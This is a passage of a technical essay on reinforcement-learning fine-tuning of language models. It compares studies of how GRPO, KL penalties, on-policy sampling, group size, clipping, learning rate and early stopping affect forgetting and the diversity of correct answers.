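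Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally don't satisfy the first assumption and that this may prevent exact convergence. They present the theorem as an explanation of a tendency, and the experiments are stronger evidence for that tendency than the proof is.

### On-policy data or the penalty?

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the role of the KL term by comparing GRPO with $\beta=0.05$ and $\beta=0$. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, and measured accuracy on tasks they had not trained on, including mathematics and two safety tests. The two settings had similar trade-offs between learning and forgetting, except when Llama was trained on instruction following.

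The gap between RL and supervised training was far larger. On Countdown, supervised training of Llama-3.1-8B on a bigger model's solutions raised accuracy by 25.5 points but lowered performance on other tasks by 36.4 points. GRPO raised Countdown accuracy by 60.4 points with no loss on other tasks. Plain REINFORCE also caused no loss, but it raised accuracy by only 7.5 points. The GRPO runs updated the policy immediately after each batch of samples, so clipping had no effect and can't explain the result.

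Supervised training on the model's own correct answers, sampled once at the start, still caused severe forgetting. This is surprising after the digit experiment, because with enough samples those answers follow the filtered model. The forgetting probably occurred because the trained model did not match its target. Chen and colleagues drew only five responses per prompt and trained on the correct ones for two epochs, which makes overfitting likely. Resampling at the start of every epoch removed most of the forgetting and took less computation than sampling at every step.

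Chen and colleagues also question how well KL predicts forgetting. Across their smaller models, methods and tasks, the correlation between forward KL and the drop on other tasks was 0.52. When they trained Llama-3.2-1B on general knowledge, learning from its own answers led to a smaller KL than learning from a larger model's answers (39 versus 48), but a larger loss of accuracy on other tasks (34.6 points versus 28.9). Pooling the tasks makes a high correlation harder to get, because KL values on Countdown were in the hundreds while some on general knowledge were below 10. The reversal within a single task is better evidence that KL alone doesn't determine forgetting.

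On-policy sampling doesn't always prevent forgetting. In a simulation with bell-shaped distributions, the on-policy method kept the old distribution almost intact while learning a nearby new one, but it also began to forget as the new one moved farther away.

### Correct answers that small groups miss

The two-response example used exact gradients. Real training sees only a few samples per prompt, which creates another way to lose B. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the policy without containing a particular rare answer. If the pass rate is $s$ and the rare answer has probability $\tau$, a group of $N$ samples does this with probability

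$$(1-\tau)^N-(s-\tau)^N-(1-s)^N .$$

The first term is the chance of missing the rare answer. The other two subtract the groups in which every answer passes or every answer fails, because their advantages are all zero. For B, with $s=0.15$ and $\tau=0.05$, the probability is 0.17 for groups of two, 0.39 for groups of eight and 0.04 for groups of 64. It is lower for small groups because they often produce no update, and for large groups because they usually include B. Groups of eight, a common choice, are close to the worst case here.

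When such an update raises A's probability, B can lose probability even as the total pass rate rises. In a simulation with 128,000 possible responses, 10,000 of them correct, the total pass rate rose for every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of the initially correct responses lost probability.

Experiments with Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. The table gives averages over six mathematics benchmarks. Every run has $\beta=0$ except the one with the penalty.

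| Training | Samples per prompt | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 10.9 | 70.5 |
| GRPO | 2 | 36.2 | 75.0 |
| GRPO | 8 | 37.3 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | 32 | 39.2 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, learning rate reduced by a third | 8 | 37.8 | 69.2 |
| GRPO, KL penalty with $\beta=0.001$ | 8 | 37.2 | 72.0 |
| F-GRPO | 8 | 38.6 | 70.3 |

F-GRPO multiplies a group's advantages by $(1-\hat s)^\gamma$, where $\hat s$ is the share of the group that passed. With $\gamma=0.5$, a group with one pass in eight keeps 94% of its update and a group with seven passes keeps 35%. The weight is the same for every response in a group, so it doesn't favour rare answers directly. In the two-response example, training would follow almost the same path more slowly. The weighting helps by slowing training most when a prompt is nearly solved, which is when B loses probability fastest for each point of accuracy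 gained.

In runs that otherwise matched, adding the penalty raised pass@256 by 7.9 points and lowered pass@1 by 0.1. That is a larger benefit than most earlier comparisons found. The penalty also beat F-GRPO on coverage, though not on accuracy. Plyusov and colleagues chose the coefficient from two values and picked checkpoints by pass@1 on the same benchmarks, so small differences in the table mean little.

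Coverage can fall because of interference between prompts as well as the loss of alternative answers. Plyusov and colleagues also trained a small model on mazes with exactly one accepted route. Coverage on unseen mazes often fell early in GRPO training before recovering. This drop must reflect interference between prompts, because no maze had a second correct answer to lose.

### Close in KL but less varied

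These findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Shenfeld et al. and Chen et al. mostly measure whether a model still answers other kinds of question correctly, while Sinha et al. and Plyusov et al. measure how many correct answers the model can still find.

The second kind of loss barely changes the KL divergence. In the two-response example, the gradient-trained policy and the tilted distribution can both have a 99% pass rate, but the first gives A 21.5 times the probability of B, while the second keeps the ratio at two. Their reverse KL divergences from the reference model are 2.08 and 1.82 nats, and the forward divergences are 3.56 and 3.49. Most of the divergence in both cases comes from no longer failing. A policy can therefore be among the always-passing policies closest to the reference model and still give almost all its probability to one answer.

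One of the runs in *F-GRPO* shows both outcomes. The model was tested on instruction following, logic puzzles and science questions, none of which were in the training data. After GRPO with eight samples per prompt, average pass@1 rose from 9.3% to 17.1%, while pass@256 fell from 70.7% to 55.9%. There was no sign of forgetting in pass@1, but the model could no longer solve many questions within 256 attempts that it could solve before training.

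The evidence on the penalty also fits this distinction. Removing the penalty made little difference to forgetting in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments, where on-policy sampling already protected other abilities, but it made a large difference to coverage in Plyusov and colleagues' experiments. The two groups used different models, tasks and coefficients, so testing this interpretation requires measuring forgetting and coverage in the same runs.

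### Other ways to restrain the policy

Recipes without a fixed reference model still restrain the policy in other ways. Most of these limit only the size of each step.

| Method | What it limits | Does it limit total distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Change in token probabilities within a batch | No |
| KL to the previous policy | Divergence per update | No |
| Resetting the reference model | Divergence since the last reset | Only between resets |
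| Moving-average reference | Distance from recent policies | No |
| Small learning rate | Change in parameters per update | Only for a fixed number of updates |
| Early stopping | Length of the run, or measured divergence | Yes, if the rule uses divergence |

Clipping at the usual 20% lets a token's probability rise from 0.01 to above 0.9 in 25 batches. Even within a batch, the probability can move past the 20% limit, because updates for other tokens can also change it.

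*A KL penalty toward the previous policy* also limits only the size of each step. KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so a hundred steps of 0.0001 nats in the same direction lead to a total of about 1 nat, not 0.01. If each update reaches its exact optimum, the penalty produces the exponentiated update, which keeps A and B in proportion and the divergence on a prompt at or below $-\log p$ nats. Taking a few noisy gradient steps per batch doesn't guarantee this.

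Resetting the reference model, as in ProRL, NVIDIA's recipe for long training runs, lets the policy move further after each reset, but the penalty no longer corrects earlier drift. If output A was originally twice as likely as output B and has become seven times as likely by the time of a reset, the penalty then pulls the policy toward the seven-to-one ratio.

*EMA Policy Gradient*, by Zhang and Ba, uses a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference model, so the reference changes gradually instead of through sudden resets. If each update moves the average 1% of the way to the current policy, it trails a steadily moving policy by about 100 updates. The penalty then limits how fast the policy moves, because it grows when the policy moves quickly and fades to zero when the policy stops, wherever it stops.

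*A small learning rate* limits how much the parameters change at each update, but the total change also depends on the number of updates. With exact gradients, a lower rate would slow the two-response policy without changing its path. In practice, a lower rate probably helps because the updates average over more samples before the policy has moved far, so one unrepresentative group is less likely to remove a rare answer. In the Qwen2.5-7B runs, lowering the rate by a third recovered 5.1 points of pass@256 and slightly raised pass@1. The trade-off was less favourable in supervised training, where Chen and colleagues found that a lower rate reduced forgetting but the model failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more epochs.

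*Early stopping* can limit the total distance directly if training ends when the measured divergence from the starting model reaches a chosen value. This requires evaluating the starting model only occasionally, and the divergence never enters the gradient. Early stopping also limits drift among correct answers. For example, stopping the two-response policy at a 90% pass rate leaves A about seven times as likely as B instead of 21 times. But the same stopping point applies to every prompt. By the time the policy has improved on hard prompts, many updates may have gone to easy ones that it had already almost solved.
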